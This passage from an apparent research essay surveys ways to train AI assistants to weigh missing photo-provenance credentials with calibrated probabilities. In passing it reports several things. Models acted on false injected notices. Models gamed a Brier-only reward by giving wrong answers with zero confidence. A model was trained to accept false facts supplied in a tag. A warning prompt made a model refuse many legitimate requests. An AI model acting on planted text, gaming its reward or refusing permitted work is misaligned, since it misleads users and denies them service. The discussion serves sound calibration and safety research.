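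Kanaan and colleagues ran the closest published experiment. They trained two small open models on 249 false notices, where the model should refuse, and 249 genuine ones, where it should act. For comparison, they trained other copies only on genuine notices. The table shows how the models handled real scams and false claims they hadn't seen in training.

| Model and test | Attacks acted on, untrained | After genuine notices only | After both kinds | Genuine requests done correctly, after both kinds |
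| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, rates credibility first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rates credibility first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.0% |

Training on both kinds of notice worked much better when the model had to rate credibility first. An assistant might similarly weigh a missing credential correctly when a user asks for a probability, but ignore it when the user only wants a caption for the picture. The training set should therefore include both kinds of request.

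But the experiment taught models to choose between acting and refusing, and a missing credential should usually change a probability only slightly. Nobody has shown that supervised training can teach a model to lower an estimate by 0.1 percentage points for one source and by 69 for another.

### Imitating a Bayesian calculator

Another approach is to train a model on the guesses of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It must work out how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. The Bayesian program starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely, then updates their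 probabilities after each round based on the user's choice.

Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of each model on the program's guesses about which flights users preferred and another on the flights users actually preferred. After five rounds, the untrained version of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, picked the right flight 37% of the time. Training on users' actual preferences raised this to 61%, and training on the program's guesses raised it to 76%. The program reached 81%.

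A teacher that is often wrong works better than one that is always right. The evidence in the early rounds isn't enough to determine the correct answer, so a model that copies correct answers may learn to be too certain. The same could happen with photographs. If unsigned files from a certain outlet have a 21% chance of being genuine, a model trained on the truth is given "genuine" for some files and "fabricated" for others and must learn the rate from many examples, while a model trained on the calculator's output is given 21% every time.

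The skill also carried over to other tasks. Training only on flights raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels, and from 54% to 73% at recommending products in a web shop. This is encouraging because a model trained on simulations would have to handle real disputes about photographs, which are messier.

In a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the model trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program's best choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. However, the trained models placed more probability on their top choice than the program did. This doesn't change which flight a model recommends, but turning a 60% estimate for a photograph into 80% would mislead the user. A provenance version should therefore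 train the model on the calculator's probabilities and not just on its verdicts.

The model would also copy the calculator's mistakes. If the calculator assumed that half of all phone pictures arrive signed, the model would learn to distrust unsigned phone pictures. Qiu and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the benefit extends to larger models or to ones trained to reason in words.

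### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

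Here correctness is 1 or 0. Suppose that 90% of pictures like the flood photograph are genuine, and the model answers "genuine". The table shows its score at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if genuine | Reward if fabricated | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 |

If the true probability is p and the stated confidence is q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q equals p, so a model loses reward if it drops to 60% only because the photograph is unsigned or if it claims certainty.

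Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with the usual reward, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still far too large for judging photographs, so a developer would need to include provenance cases in the training.

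A badly designed reward can teach a model to give wrong answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models with the Brier score as the only reward. A model can then avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. When they added a reward for correctness but doubled the Brier penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions with missing paragraphs was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% when the reward counted only correctness.

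For provenance, the developer can avoid this problem by always asking for the probability that the picture is genuine. The model then has no separate answer to get wrong on purpose, and the Brier score is enough. The developer also has to score refusals, because if every number were penalized and refusals were not, the model would do best by always refusing. Scoring a refusal as an answer of 50% removes that incentive.

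Reinforcement learning is most useful for teaching an assistant what to do next, such as asking for the original file or searching for earlier copies. The developer sees only the result of the step the assistant took. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning. That might help when a model's reasoning treats a missing credential as strong evidence against the content, but the model then gives a moderate numerical estimate.

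### Too many fakes in the training data

A proper score rewards a model for giving the true probability in the training data, which may be wrong for the pictures users send. Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 genuine pictures and 500 fakes, almost all of them unsigned. The best estimate that an unsigned picture in this set is genuine is about 50%. If 90% of users' pictures are genuine, the model's estimate will be about 40 points too low, even though it scored perfectly in training.

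How the developer collects genuine pictures can also distort the likelihood ratio. Suppose 400 of the 500 genuine pictures are signed samples from camera makers, and none of the 500 fakes is signed. Only 100 of the 600 unsigned pictures are then genuine, or 17%. The model learns to divide the odds that a picture is genuine by five whenever a credential is missing, as if 80% of the genuine pictures it receives in use were signed.

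Giving each genuine picture a weight of 1.8 and each fake a weight of 0.2 restores the 90% prior. But in the second set, an unsigned picture would still have only a 64% chance of being genuine. The share of genuine pictures that carry credentials must also be realistic, or the prompts must state the rates and vary them from case to case.

The balance of training data affects an image detector's errors. In *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), training a detector on more fakes than real images raised its accuracy on fakes from 88.4% to 92.2% but lowered its accuracy on real images from 95.4% to 92.3%. Overall accuracy on the test set hardly changed, but among 1,000 images of which 900 are real, the detector would wrongly flag about 28 more real images and catch only about four more fakes.

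Leaving fakes out of the training data doesn't work either. In the experiment by Kanaan and colleagues, models trained only on genuine notices acted on nearly every attack.

Training text about deceivers may affect how a model judges people in general. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a model on documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI assistants. The copy trained on accounts of exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. The model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when such documents made up 1% of the training text. This is a reason to test whether a model trained on many examples of forgery also becomes suspicious of honest users, although the study didn't involve photographs.

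### Keeping adoption rates out of the weights

A model should learn in training how to use adoption rates, but it should look up the current rates when it answers. Rates can change within months, as they did for signed routing records in China. If a major phone maker started signing every photograph by default, a model relying on last year's rates from its training data would give missing credentials too little weight until it was retrained.

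Retraining may not fully correct a model's outdated estimate of the adoption rate. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and then on truthful corrections. The models gave the right answer again when asked directly, but their decisions that depended on it didn't recover. A model could similarly quote the new adoption rate but keep judging photographs by the old one.

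A better source is a public table that the assistant consults during the conversation. Each entry would give the type of source, file type, route, tool, number of files counted and date. IPTC's monthly survey, for example, could supply the entry for news sites. If an entry is old, the assistant can use a wider range. If a source has no entry, the assistant can use the entry for a broader class and tell the user that it did.

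Models may need training before they rely on such a table. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept facts supplied inside a special tag, even false ones. On simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training, the model accepted 9% of the facts before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. A developer could use the same method to train a model to rely on supplied adoption rates.

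A deceiver could also exploit this by writing "99% of phones now sign their photographs" in a caption to discredit a real picture, so the assistant should accept rates only from a channel that users and web pages can't write to. That may not be enough, because after the training, a measure of whether the model internally treats a statement as false also fell somewhat for false statements outside the tag. The developer should therefore test whether the model has become more gullible in general.

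### Whether a simple rule would do as well

The easiest alternative to training is a fixed rule that a missing credential never changes the estimate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes roughly this view, describing a C2PA record as evidence when present and "silent when absent". Anyone can check whether an assistant follows the rule, and for most pictures today it is more accurate than a badly trained model would be. But it fails for a source that signs nearly everything, because a missing credential is then informative.

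A system instruction is easy to change, but a general warning can make a model too distrustful. Kanaan and colleagues added a warning about false information to the prompt for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of legitimate requests it completed also fell, from 89% to 48%. Asking a model to think about its uncertainty is safer but may achieve little. When Damani and colleagues did this with a model trained on the usual reward, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

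Having the assistant call a calculator as a tool avoids many of these problems. The assistant supplies the prior, source and route, and the tool looks up the rates and returns the new probability. Qiu and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which a model stated its beliefs and a separate program made the decision, and found that it beat the model alone on simple tasks. The arithmetic for a missing credential is simple enough for this approach, and an outside auditor could inspect every step.

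The calculator can't decide whether a picture is an original or a screenshot, notice that one screenshot explains two failed checks, or write an answer that leaves the reader with the right impression, so training should concentrate on those skills. Until someone shows that a trained model does these things well, it is probably best to use the fixed rule for ordinary pictures and a calculator for sources with measured signing rates.

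### False precision, adaptation and self-interest

An answer such as "89.95%" suggests more precision than the assistant has, because the prior is usually much less certain than that. The assistant can still calculate with exact numbers and then tell the user "probably genuine, roughly 60% to 90%". If the range is too wide to help with the user's decision, the assistant should decline to give one.

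Deceivers can also adapt to a policy once they know it. If the assistant doubts unsigned originals from a news agency but excuses screenshots, a deceiver will present a fake as a screenshot. The assistant should then look for evidence that the deceiver doesn't control, such as whether the agency's own website has the picture. Developers can add such tricks to the simulated training cases, but they will need to keep adding new ones. Kanaan and colleagues didn't test their trained models against attackers who adapt.

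A provider may also favour its own signing system. OpenAI and Google both mark the output of their AI tools and run assistants that judge pictures, so they could gain if users distrusted material without their marks. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that C2PA is an industry-led effort, not a government or international standard. The bias could also be unintentional, because a company's training data may contain more of its own marks than anyone else's.

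An outside tester can check for this by changing the signer's name in a set of cases while keeping the stated adoption and misuse rates the same. The model's estimates shouldn't change. The tester can do the same with missing signals by changing which company's mark the tool failed to find. An independent body should also maintain the table of adoption rates, because a company that overstated its own rate would make every picture without its signature look more suspicious.
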